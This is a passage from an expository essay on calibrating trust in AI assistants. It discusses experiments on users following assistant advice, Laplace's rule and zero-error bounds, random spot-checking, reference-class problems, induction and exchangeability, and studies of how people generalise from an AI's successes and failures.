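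Following the assistant on the fifth question was always a mistake, because it argued for a false answer and against the correct answer that the student had been surest of. The 67 percent who followed the assistant with the perfect record therefore gave up a true belief that they had held with great confidence. Feedback made people less likely to be misled by the bad assistant, but more likely to accept a single false answer from the good one.

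In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about, and the assistant answered it correctly about half the time. People switched to the assistant's answer more often. With feedback, 95 percent switched when the assistant had always been right, 80 percent when it had been right half the time and 61 percent when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90, 88 and 89 percent, so four wrong answers in a row made almost no difference.

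Participants without feedback still noticed some of the assistant's errors. When it disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the second experiment, they accepted its answer 83 percent of the time if it was always right and 53 percent if it was always wrong. Although they often rejected individual false answers, they did not come to trust the assistant less. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own view but not to conclude that the assistant is unreliable, unless some authority confirms it.

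Trust also started high instead of building up slowly as the record grew. In the fourth experiment, 83 percent of people whose AI adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation adopted its answer. With so little room to rise, trust mostly stayed where it was or fell when feedback exposed mistakes. Someone in this position is confident before she has checked anything, and she can correct that confidence only by learning of the adviser's errors.

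The fourth experiment also compared AI advisers with human advisers, who were other participants. Everyone who received advice got feedback. Across all conversations, the AI persuaded people 83 percent of the time and the humans 65 percent. In the last conversation, 90 percent of people followed an AI that had always been right, and 55 percent followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 percent, too close to show any effect of the record. The researchers hadn't told people whether their adviser was human, but 94 percent of those who talked to the AI recognized that it was an AI.

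The human advisers had no special knowledge and had to defend an answer that the researchers picked at random, so the results don't show that people trust AI more than human experts. Even when that answer was true, the human advisers made false statements in 35 percent of their conversations, compared with 5 percent for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. An adviser who gives absurd reasons for a correct answer may well deserve less credit for it.

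The study's design limits how far the percentages apply to everyday use. Participants had five short conversations in one sitting and earned nothing extra for accuracy. In the first three experiments they were students at one American university, and the fourth, with a broader group, had no version without feedback. Ordinary assistants also make most of their mistakes without being told to defend a falsehood, and few people have one that is wrong every time. Ruth has used hers for months and gets some feedback, though it is imperfect. Still, the difference between feedback and no feedback appeared both when the researchers compared separate experiments and when they assigned people at random, so it is probably not due to who took part.

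### Errors that nobody notices

Jones and colleagues expect clear feedback to be rare outside the laboratory. People usually ask about things they don't know. Financial or dietary advice may take years to prove good or bad, and a failed job application has many possible causes besides a poor cover letter. Some historical questions never get a decisive answer.

When a user misses errors, an assistant seems more accurate than it is. Suppose Ruth asks 200 questions and 40 of the answers are wrong, so the assistant's accuracy is 80 percent. If she notices 10 of the errors and assumes the other 190 answers are right, she will think its accuracy is 95 percent. The error rate a user sees is the true error rate multiplied by the share of errors the user notices, in this case 20 percent times one quarter, or 5 percent.

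She is also unlikely to notice the same share of wrong answers in every subject. Suppose 40 of the 200 questions were about programs, and she caught all 8 wrong answers because the programs failed. The other 160 questions, mostly about history, produced 32 wrong answers, of which she caught 2. The assistant is 80 percent accurate on both groups, but to Ruth it looks 80 percent accurate on programs and almost 99 percent accurate on everything else, so she will trust it more on the questions where she misses most of its mistakes.

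Checking only the answers that look odd distorts the record in a different way. If Ruth looked up 20 suspicious answers and found her 10 errors among them, half of the answers she checked were wrong. That doesn't make the assistant 50 percent accurate, because she picked those answers for looking wrong. She would get 50 percent if she counted only the answers she checked and 95 percent if she counted all of them, and neither figure is close to the assistant's true accuracy.

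### What a clean run shows

Now suppose that someone has scored every answer properly and all of them were correct. How sure should she be of the next one?

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given that it has always risen before. His method also applies to an assistant's run of correct answers. Let p be the assistant's true accuracy, and suppose that before seeing any answers we consider every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. An assistant with accuracy p gives n correct answers in a row with probability pⁿ, so after seeing such a run we give more weight to higher values of p. The weighted average of p is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is the probability that the next answer is right. We would get the same result by adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to the record and calculating the fraction correct.

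Doctors face a similar question when an operation has gone well every time so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons remember a simple formula, which it credits to the statistician James Hanley. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided n is larger than 30. The same formula applies when an assistant has given n answers and none were wrong.

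It is easy to see where the 3 comes from. If an assistant's error rate is e, the chance that it gives n right answers in a row is (1 − e) to the power n. One looks for the error rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening. For long runs that rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Any higher error rate would make the clean run more surprising still. For shorter runs one can solve the equation exactly, as in this table:

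| Correct answers, with no errors | Chance that the next is right (Laplace) | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 53% |
| 20 | 95% | 14% |
| 100 | 99% | 3% |
| 300 | 99.7% | 1% |

An assistant that gets one answer in ten wrong will still give twenty correct answers in a row about 12 percent of the time, so a run of twenty doesn't rule out an error rate that high. To be confident that the error rate is below 1 percent, a user would need to check about 300 answers, more than most people ever will, and find no mistakes.

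The Laplace column gives a single estimate of the error rate, while the bound column gives the highest error rate that wouldn't make the record very surprising. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that people who mix the two may compare risks incoherently. For example, suppose one assistant gets 20 answers out of 20 right and another gets 95 out of 100. If we compare the first one's bound of 14 percent with the second one's observed error rate of 5 percent, the first looks nearly three times as bad. Laplace's rule, applied to both, puts their error rates at 4.5 and 5.9 percent, slightly in favour of the first.

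Laplace's starting point is also open to question. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) point out that there are several ways to represent knowing nothing in advance, and that they can give conflicting results. After 20 correct answers, the chance that the next is wrong is 4.5 percent under Laplace's version and 2.4 percent under another common one, named after Harold Jeffreys. They recommend using whatever one does know. Suppose careful tests had found that assistants get 30 percent of questions about local deadlines wrong, and a user gave this finding the weight of 20 answers, 6 of them wrong. If she then checked 20 deadlines herself and found no errors, she would have 6 errors in 40 answers and should put the chance of another error at 15 percent.

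The table also shows why it was sensible for students with feedback and a helpful assistant to side with it in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues. They had seen the assistant get four answers out of four right, and had learned that two of their own four confident answers were wrong. By Laplace's rule, the assistant had an 83 percent chance of being right the fifth time. Across the experiments, when participants were at least 90 percent confident in an answer, they were wrong 45 percent of the time. Siding with the assistant failed because the researchers had arranged for its fifth answer to be false, and no student could see that this case differed from the other four.

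All of this arithmetic assumes that each answer had the same chance of being wrong, that one error doesn't make another more or less likely, and that the new question comes from the same pool as the old ones. Twenty questions about one bread recipe, all answered from one web page, are closer to a single observation than to twenty. A hundred easy questions support a bound of 3 percent only for easy questions. Ruth has no checked answers about local elections, so n is zero for that class and Laplace's rule gives one half, which reflects only the assumption she started with.

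The arithmetic also assumes that the scorer catches every error. If Ruth notices only a quarter of the errors, 100 answers without a noticed error are compatible with a true error rate of up to 12 percent.

### Keeping a fair record

Memory is a poor way to keep count. People may not give errors and corrections equal weight, even when they see both. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a human adviser, and in some versions an AI helped catch the adviser's mistakes. People trusted the adviser less after a mistake but didn't trust the AI more for catching it, whereas a written tally would have counted each catch in the AI's favor.

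The most useful habit is to choose at random which answers to check. Ruth could roll a die before she reads each answer and look it up whenever she rolls a six. If she asks 30 questions a week, that makes about five checks a week and 20 a month. She should roll before reading because otherwise she will check the answers that surprise her and skip the ones that sound right. If she had checked 50 of her 200 answers this way, she could have expected to find about 10 errors, the same number she noticed by accident. But 10 errors in 50 checked answers suggest an accuracy of 80 percent, with a margin of roughly 67 to 89 percent, while 10 errors in 200 mostly unchecked answers had suggested 95 percent.

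She should check answers against a source that doesn't depend on the assistant, such as the county's own page or a reference book. If she can't find one, she should mark the answer "unknown" and leave it out of the percentage. If many answers are unknown, the percentage describes only the questions that are easy to look up, which may be the ones assistants answer best.

Next, she should score each answer before considering excuses for it. There is usually some excuse for a wrong date, such as a vague question, a rule that had changed the week before, or an error of only a day. Some of these excuses will be true and worth noting, but her next question may be just as vague, and a registration form that arrives a day late is still late. It helps to decide in advance what will count as right. She should apply the same rule when she is tempted to take credit away, so a correct date counts as correct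 even if the explanation that came with it was muddled.

Finally, Ruth should note the subject of each question, and perhaps how hard it was. Huang observes that a top scientist who works only on extremely difficult problems may have a worse record than a less able colleague. If Ruth gives her hardest questions to one assistant and the easy ones to another, their overall scores will reflect how she divided the questions more than how good the assistants are. However, separating the record by subject leaves fewer checks in each group, which raises the upper bound on the error rate. Twenty clean checks in a month give an upper bound of 14 percent if she can treat them as one group. If she divides them equally among history, cooking, programs and local rules, each subject has five checks and an upper bound of 45 percent.

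## Which questions a record speaks for

Ruth could divide her record more finely than by subject, since history includes both famous battles and provincial tax rolls. Each grouping has its own success rate, and she has to decide which rate to apply to the next answer.

### One question, many success rates

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025) explain it with life insurance in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*. An insurer wants to know how likely a customer named Alice is to die within a year. It can't observe that probability, so it groups her with similar people and counts how many of them died. No one else is exactly like Alice, so the group has to include people who differ from her in some way, and different choices of group produce different probabilities.

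Choosing which group's record to use is hardest when two groups overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose Ruth asks when the Ottomans built the clock tower in a small Anatolian town. The question belongs both to Ottoman history, where the assistant has been right 95 percent of the time, and to questions about small-town buildings, where it has been right half the time. She has never asked about an Ottoman building in a small town, so she has no rate for the overlap.

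Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. This gives Ruth a good reason to prefer "Ottoman history" to "everything I have ever asked", but it doesn't settle the clock tower question. It is least useful for the county deadline, where she most needs it, because her narrowest class there has no members. Wesley Salmon wanted a class so uniform that no further division would change its success rate. Roth and Tolbert point out that nobody can confirm that a class meets this standard, because finite data can't rule out every division that might change the rate. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem of choosing a class affects every account of probability substantial enough to guide our beliefs, so Ruth can't avoid it by saying that her 90 percent only measures how sure she feels.

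People often choose the class that is easiest to notice. Roth and Tolbert retell an incident at a Washington club where a white woman handed the historian John Hope Franklin her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Franklin, a member of the club, was Black, as were most of the attendants. But every attendant wore a uniform, so she could have told from his clothes that he wasn't one. Ruth makes a milder version of this mistake if she groups her question about the deadline with her other questions about dates.

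Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks for anyone who makes many predictions. Two statistical models of an assistant's accuracy may both fit the data so far, even though one predicts 90 percent accuracy on questions about small-town buildings and the other predicts 50. The questions on which the models disagree form a new reference class. Someone can test the assistant on a sample of those questions, find that at least one model is wrong, and correct it. A company that tests an assistant on thousands of questions can do this repeatedly. Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains for single cases, so this method can't give Ruth a unique probability for one deadline. But if she is torn between two success rates, she will learn more by checking a few questions on which they differ than by checking twenty more recipes.

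### The same problem in the theory of knowledge

Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe a woman named Smith who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree nearby. Her belief came from seeing something, from identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and from identifying a tree behind a solid object, the windowpane. People are fairly reliable at the first, very reliable at the second, and unreliable at the third, since most solid objects aren't transparent. The generality problem is that a reliabilist has to explain which of these success rates determines whether Smith's belief is justified.

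Conee and Feldman require a general rule for choosing the description of a process, because otherwise we could first decide whether a belief is justified and then pick a description to match. They argue that everyday categories don't provide such a rule. A quick glance is enough to learn that there is a tree in the yard but not how many leaves it has, so "beliefs from a quick glance" includes both excellent and worthless beliefs. Narrower categories still include cases that differ, such as in whether the viewer is drunk or knows the species. They conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak", and PhilArchive's overview of the debate reports no agreement that any later proposal succeeds.

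Ruth has no theory of justification to defend, but Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, argues that the problem arises for anyone who believes something because its source is reliable. In his example, Paula does a few thousand sums between noon and 4:55 while balancing her checkbook. In the next five minutes she forms absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends them by pointing out that nearly all the beliefs she formed between noon and five are true. Her argument has the same form as a good one, in which you believe what someone tells you about Lincoln because you know they are reliable on US history.

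Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, replies that Bishop's examples don't raise the problem for every theory of justification. Whoever is right, we can see that Paula's class is a bad one without a rule that sorts all classes into good and bad, because doing sums correctly has nothing to do with predicting her future. Ruth reasons rather like Paula if she puts a county deadline in the same class as hundreds of recipes and relies on the overall success rate. Her mistake is harder to notice because "things I have asked the assistant" seems a much more natural class than "beliefs I formed between noon and five".

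Two of the proposed solutions give Ruth some practical help. In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons groups beliefs by the exact step-by-step procedure that produced them and the variables that affect how it runs. Looking up the product of two numbers in a table and multiplying them by the school method are different processes, even if they give the same answer. Seeing in bright light and seeing in dim light may use the same procedure, but Lyons separates them because the light affects how it works. He is writing about human minds, but applied to an assistant, his approach would separate answers that came from a web search from answers that came from training alone. The amount of training text about a subject would matter in much the same way as the light, although Ruth can only guess how much there was.

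Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, points out that AI systems can be very reliable on some inputs and hopeless on others. One image-recognition model identified vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misidentified them in 97 percent of possible poses, and mistook a motor scooter doing a wheelie for a parachute. Programs that classified people's gender from photographs were about 99 percent accurate for white men but only 65 percent accurate for the group they classified worst.

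Buijsman therefore counts only cases with similar content and similar input. If a system reports a hammer in a picture, we should look at how it did on similar pictures where it reported a hammer or should have reported one. For Ruth, the relevant cases would be questions about registration deadlines in places like her county. He wants the range of cases to be reasonably large but not too large, and doesn't say exactly how large.

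The scooter example shows the risk of judging similarity by eye, since a wheelie makes little difference to a human viewer. Wording can matter in the same way. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that a model may answer a question correctly in one phrasing and incorrectly in another, and that overall accuracy can hide this. It suggests also measuring how often a model is right on every phrasing of a question and how often on at least one. When Ruth checks an answer, she tests only one phrasing, so even asking the same question in other words goes a little beyond her record.

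### Why some regularities support predictions

Any two questions are alike in some respects, so Ruth needs to know which similarities matter. Nelson Goodman posed a general version of this problem in *The New Riddle of Induction*. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have some reason to think other pieces do, but if one man in a room is a third son, we have no reason to think the other men are. Both inferences go from one member of a group to the rest, so their form can't explain why only the first is good.

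Goodman then invented the word "grue", which applies to things that we examine before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Before that date, every emerald we have examined is both green and grue. The same observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the first implies that emeralds we first examine later will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue.

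Ruth's record likewise fits the generalization that the assistant is usually right and, equally well, the generalization that it is usually right except about local elections, because she has never checked an answer about local elections. Another hundred good recipes would also fit both. Nobody seriously expects emeralds to turn out grue, but it is quite believable that an assistant would do badly on local elections.

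Goodman's solution was to favour terms people have long used in predictions, such as "green". This doesn't help much with assistants, because people have been predicting their answers for only a few years and the assistants have kept changing.

Norton (2003) gives a more useful answer in *A Material Theory of Induction*. He argues that every sound induction depends on some fact about its subject, and that no pattern of inductive argument works everywhere. For example, a chemist who finds that some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C may infer that all bismuth does, but finding that some samples of wax melt at 91°C doesn't justify the same inference about all wax. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

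The phrase "answers from my assistant" is more like "wax" than "bismuth" because it covers answers that rest on thousands of agreeing texts, on one web page, or on almost nothing. When Ruth infers that the assistant will be right about some famous Ottoman dates because it was right about others, her inference is supported by the many books that give those dates. Those books have no bearing on the county deadline, so there she would need a different fact, such as that the assistant usually finds the county's current page and reads it correctly.

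Norton's approach is useful because it gives Ruth a fact to investigate. She would struggle to say how risky it is in general to expect more of the same, but she can find out how many pages state her county's deadline. She may need further inductions to establish the supporting fact, which Norton accepts as an ordinary part of inquiry. Such facts can also have exceptions. Sulfur, for example, is an element but comes in several forms with different melting points.

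*The Facts of the Matter* (2022) objects that the main disputes about induction concern its proper standards and aims, which facts about the subject being studied can't settle. On Norton's theory, facts about county web pages may help Ruth estimate that an answer has an 80 percent chance of being right, but she still has to decide whether 80 percent is enough.

### When old and new questions are exchangeable

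Statisticians call the condition for treating past and new cases alike exchangeability. A series of answers is exchangeable if the probability of any pattern of right and wrong answers depends only on how many are right, not on which ones. Knowing a question's order or origin then does not help predict whether the answer is right.

Ruth can test this by imagining a card for each past question, with "right" or "wrong" on the hidden side, and one more card for the new question. If she would bet on the new card at the same odds as any other, she can apply the old success rate to it. If she would want better odds because the new card is about the county deadline, the questions are not exchangeable for her.

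Bruno de Finetti proved that if an exchangeable series could go on forever, we can reason as though every answer had the same unknown chance of being right. This is the assumption behind Laplace's rule.

Questions can be exchangeable even if some are harder than others. If Ruth put easy and hard questions in a hat and drew one without looking, it would be exchangeable with the others she had drawn that way. Once she reads it and recognizes it as one of the hard ones, it is no longer exchangeable with them. Exchangeability therefore depends on what she knows, and a friend who hasn't read the question could reasonably give a different probability that the assistant will answer it correctly.

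Professional testers have the same difficulty. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing language models on safety, security and privacy, treats an old set of test questions and a new set as two samples from the same domain, and compares how models rank on each. If the rankings disagree, it checks where. Disagreement on only some kinds of question suggests a fault in the test, such as lumping different abilities together, while disagreement spread evenly across all kinds suggests weaknesses in particular models.

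A model can score much lower in actual use than in a test. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) analyses a case in which language models scored 95 percent in evaluation and 34 percent in deployment. It attributes 31 of the 61 lost points to assumptions about the task, meaning the test didn't represent the conditions of use, and the other 30 to assumptions about whether the scoring measured the outcome that mattered. Ruth should therefore check whether the questions behind any published score resembled hers, and whether the testers counted as right what she would.

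### When the mix of questions changes

A success rate can mislead even if every answer was scored correctly. Suppose a user asks 90 questions about well-documented facts and 10 about niche facts, which few documents state. The assistant is right 95 percent of the time on the well-documented facts and 45 percent of the time on the niche ones. We can expect 85.5 right answers from the first group and 4.5 from the second, for an overall accuracy of 90 percent, but the next niche answer has only a 45 percent chance of being right.

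The 90 percent figure is the chance that the assistant answers a question correctly when we know only that the question comes from the same mix. It is wrong for any question the user can classify, which she can usually do, at least roughly, by reading it. The figure is a little too low for well-documented questions and twice as high as it should be for niche ones.

Overall accuracy also changes with the mix, even if the assistant stays exactly the same:

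| Share of niche questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 30% | 80% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 100% | 45% |

Her questions may well become more niche as her trust grows. Someone who starts with recipes and famous dates, and finds the answers good, has a reason to ask harder and more obscure questions. If half her questions are now niche, she will be wrong to expect the 90 percent accuracy that encouraged her to ask them. She may also think the assistant has become worse, when only her questions have changed.

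The user has a precise accuracy figure, but it is for the wrong class of questions. A separate record for niche questions would cover the right class, but it would be too short to give a precise figure. In the example, it contains ten answers, of which the assistant would probably get four or five right. If it got five right, the assistant's true accuracy on niche questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 76 percent.

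### How far to borrow from the general record

She can combine the two. Suppose an assistant has been right 90 percent of the time in other subjects, and she has checked four niche answers and found two of them right. Her estimate for the next niche answer is

(0.9*m* + 2) / (*m* + 4)

Here *m* is a number she chooses based on how alike she thinks the subjects are. The formula counts the general record as *m* extra niche answers, 90 percent of them right, and adds these to the four she checked. Laplace's rule adds its two imaginary answers in the same way.

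If she thinks the subjects are fairly similar and sets *m* at 10, the estimate is 11/14, or 79 percent. If she thinks they have little in common and sets *m* at 2, it is 3.8/6, or 63 percent. At *m* = 0 she ignores the general record, and the estimate is two out of four, or 50 percent. *m* measures how relevant the general record is to niche questions, so it can be small even if that record contains a thousand answers.

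Choosing *m* is easier if she imagines that the first niche answer she checks is wrong, and asks how far her estimate would fall from 90 percent. If it would fall to 82 percent, her *m* is 10, and if it would fall to 60 percent, her *m* is 2.

| *m* | After one wrong answer and no others | After 2 right out of 4 | After 20 right out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 63% | 52% |
| 10 | 82% | 79% | 58% |
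| 50 | 88% | 87% | 72% |

After she has checked 40 niche answers, the estimates from *m* = 2 and *m* = 10 differ by only six points, compared with fifteen after four answers. A poor choice of *m* does less harm as she checks more answers, although a very large *m* takes many answers to overcome.

The formula has a serious weakness: with no checked answers in the new subject, it gives 90 percent for every *m* above zero. A small *m* makes the estimate change quickly with evidence but doesn't lower it. Ruth has checked no answers about local elections, so the formula would give her the general rate for the deadline. If she has reason to think that deadlines are harder than her usual questions, she needs to replace the 90 percent with a lower starting figure.

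### What makes two subjects alike

One reason to raise *m* is that Ottoman and Byzantine history both appear in encyclopedias, textbooks and many web pages, so success in one is decent evidence about the other. But far fewer texts describe Ottoman provincial tax rolls than famous Ottoman battles. An assistant's accuracy on the battles may therefore be closer to its accuracy on well-known chemistry than to its accuracy on the tax rolls.

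The choice of *m* also depends on how the assistant answers. It should be small if the assistant answered the old questions from training but will search the web for the new one. It should also be small if Ruth's old successes were programs that the assistant ran and corrected before she saw them, since it can't test a deadline that way. A shared method doesn't justify a large *m* by itself, because a web search may find a clear official page in one subject and an old newspaper article in another.

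The best way to tell whether an assistant's general record applies to a new subject is to measure how much its accuracy varies between subjects. The record is a good guide if accuracy is close to 90 percent in every subject, but a poor one if accuracy ranges from 50 to 99 percent. Under the usual statistical model behind the borrowing formula, *m* equals *g*(1 − *g*)/*v* − 1, where *g* is the average accuracy and *v* is the variance of the true accuracy across subjects. With an average of 90 percent, a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points gives an *m* of 10, and one of about 17 points gives an *m* of 2.

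Ruth can't measure this from her own notes. With only five checks in each subject, luck alone would make the scores vary by about 13 points, even if the assistant were 90 percent accurate in every subject. She would have to rely on someone who had asked hundreds of questions in each of many subjects. Those subjects would also have to include some like hers, since a test of twenty school subjects may show little variation and still leave out county offices.

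Testers often report instead whether the assistants that do best in one subject also do best in another. A strong correlation helps Ruth choose between assistants, but it doesn't mean that an assistant is equally accurate in both subjects. Suppose three assistants score 90, 94 and 98 percent on well-known facts and, in the same order, 40, 50 and 60 percent on niche ones. The correlation is perfect, but a user who expected the best assistant to be 98 percent accurate on niche questions would overestimate its accuracy by 38 points. She should start from 60 percent and adjust that figure as she checks niche answers of her own.

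## Why people carry an assistant's record too far or not far enough

Ruth could weigh carefully how far her record in one subject applies to another, but she will probably go by a quick impression of what the assistant can do. People often judge each other this way. They assume that a colleague who can write a working program can also look up a date, because programming is harder. This inference is much less reliable for an assistant, though it comes just as naturally.

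### What hard and easy problems reveal about people

Suppose a teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. Strong students solve 98 percent of easy problems and 60 percent of hard ones, while weak students solve 85 percent and 10 percent. The teacher then watches the student try one problem.

| What the student does | Strong students who do this | Weak students who do this | Chance that this student is strong |
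|---|---|---|---|
| Solves an easy problem | 98% | 85% | 54% |
| Solves a hard problem | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Fails a hard problem | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| Fails an easy problem | 2% | 15% | 12% |

A teacher learns very little when a student solves an easy problem, because nearly everyone can, but failing one is the worst sign. Solving a hard problem is good evidence that the student is strong and will probably solve the easier ones too.

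In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call this way of thinking the "Ability Model". It gives each person a single level of ability in a subject and each task a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Most modern standardized tests use models of this kind to estimate students' ability.

The model works only if the people it describes find roughly the same tasks hard. The tasks that are hard for an AI may be quite different. For example, ChatGPT passed an exam from an MBA course at the Wharton business school but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", a combination that would astonish us in a student.

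Dreyfuss and Raux use the term "human projection" for the tendency to expect an AI to find easy or hard what people find easy or hard. They describe the difficulty that a user expects a task to have for an AI as a weighted average:

expected difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

Here λ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly the user projects. At 1 she judges what is hard for the AI entirely by what is hard for people, and at 0 she judges it correctly.

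### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems, from fourth-grade to high-school level, from an international school mathematics test. Adults recruited online got 67 percent right on average, and ChatGPT 3.5 got 82 percent. The share of people who failed a problem barely helped predict whether ChatGPT would fail it. ChatGPT got roughly a fifth of the problems wrong whether they were easy or hard for people, and none of the human test-takers showed this pattern.

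The researchers then paid 911 other people to predict ChatGPT's success on individual problems. Their average prediction of 80 percent was almost exactly correct. But they expected about 90 percent on the problems that people find easiest and 65 percent on the hardest, so they trusted it too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones. Another 222 people predicted how a randomly chosen person would do. Their predictions fell about twice as steeply as problems got harder, which suggests that people only partly assume AI finds the same problems hard as humans do, or that they think machines are better at mathematics in general.

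Participants then estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different problem, and revised their estimate. A success raised their estimates more if that problem was hard for people, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy for people. The effect of difficulty was larger for successes. By the study's estimates, a success on one of the hardest problems raised confidence about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. ChatGPT's results were unrelated to how hard the problems were for people, so both successes should have raised confidence by about the same amount.

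This version of ChatGPT dates from August 2023, and current assistants are far better at mathematics. The finding about people still matters. They predicted how well ChatGPT would do from how hard the problems were for humans, although that difficulty was no guide to its performance.

### How people generalize across subjects

Mathematics is only one subject, and Ruth wants to use the assistant's record on programs and recipes to judge its answers about elections. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) made the first large measurement of such inferences in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*. They collected almost 19,000 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, including academic subjects, law, business and reasoning puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question,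 and could then change the estimate.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change how well people expected it to answer the other. A model's answer to a question about a television sitcom, for instance, should hardly affect what anyone expects of its arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's expectations, and used more of those pairs in later rounds. BERT became fairly good at this, so people's inferences follow a pattern. It predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. It also predicted that a wrong answer to a basic question about color would affect what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but that a right answer probably would not. The Ability Model would lead us to expect the same.

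Vafa and colleagues argue that we should judge a model partly by which questions people decide to give it. They imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But suppose users correctly see that the first is good only for arithmetic, and conclude that the second can do all mathematics. If they ask the second equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong, while the first model's users will get only right answers because they ask it only arithmetic.

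To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared eight models' answers with BERT's predictions of what people would believe about them. The score is higher when people believe in right answers and disbelieve wrong ones. When both counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. The researchers then weighted wrong answers 99 times as heavily, which suits someone who relies on an answer only if she is at least 99 percent sure of it. With that weighting, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence, because their good answers lead people to expect success on other questions, including some that the models get wrong.

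That last difference is small, and it is based on estimated beliefs. With such a heavy weight, the score also measures almost entirely how strongly people would disbelieve a model's wrong answers, and doesn't count how many there are. If Alpaca makes twice as many errors as GPT-4, its users will still believe far more false answers in total. So the study is a reason to be careful with a better model's remaining errors, but it doesn't justify choosing a worse model.

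### All or nothing

Someone who projects strongly tends to use an assistant for everything or for nothing. If she sees it do better than people on hard problems, she concludes that it has more ability than they do and expects it to do better on easy problems too. This can lead to over-adoption, using an AI for tasks that people do better. If she sees it fail at something easy, she may make the opposite mistake, under-adoption, and stop using it for tasks it does better than people.

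Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with two sets of mathematics problems. People solved 78 percent of the grade-school set and 23 percent of the high-school set, while the AI solved 66 percent of each. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and learned after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. At the end they chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was people for the grade-school problems and the AI for the high-school ones.

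Some participants met the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others met it as a "black box", described without reference to humans. In the Morgan group, 34 percent gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15 percent in the black-box group. The best plan was also less common in the Morgan group, at 55 percent compared with 73 percent.

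These groups had only 59 and 58 people, so the first difference is about 20 people against 9. In an earlier sample of about 300, full adoption was also less common with the black box, but the best plan was no more common. The researchers think many of those participants hadn't realized which problems people found hard, so the second time they labeled the two sets by school level. The black-box presentation also made people expect less of the AI from the start, which could reduce adoption without any change in projection. But the difference remained about as large after the researchers accounted for those expectations.

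In this experiment, over-adoption did little harm. On the final twenty problems, the best plan would produce 14.4 correct answers on average, using the AI for everything would produce 13.2, and never using it would produce only 10.1. Over-adoption would do more harm to someone whose easy tasks included something as important as registering to vote.

### When a foolish mistake drives users away

An experiment with a real chatbot shows how one kind of mistake can lead to under-adoption. Dewey, the chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org, matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked. The answers are therefore sound, but Dewey sometimes gives the answer to a different question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might be told where in the car to install one, or which baby food is best. Both answers are useless to her, but a person could more easily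 make the first mistake.

Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers from the chatbot Dewey and then two useless ones. Half the participants saw useless answers that came from reasonable misunderstandings, and the other half saw ones that came from unreasonable misunderstandings. Separate groups of parents had rated the two kinds equally useless. Confidence in the chatbot's accuracy fell 80 percent more after the unreasonable mistakes. Participants then chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a collection of parenting articles. Dewey was chosen by 49 percent of those who had seen reasonable mistakes and 39 percent of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3 percent of the first group and 1.3 percent of the second used Dewey.

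The researchers see this as projection, because a system that compares texts in its own way can make a bizarre mistake and still be accurate overall, as Dewey is. But the experiment tested only one chatbot, so it can't show whether bizarre mistakes are more common in bad chatbots than in good ones. If they are, parents who know nothing else about a chatbot are right to lose some extra confidence. It would still be a mistake to let two strange answers outweigh a long record of useful ones.

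Ruth might do the same if her assistant miscounted the letters in a word. The mistake would be some evidence of how it handles spelling, but it would hardly affect her evidence about its recipes, which comes from how the bread and stews turned out.

### Do current models find the same things hard as people?

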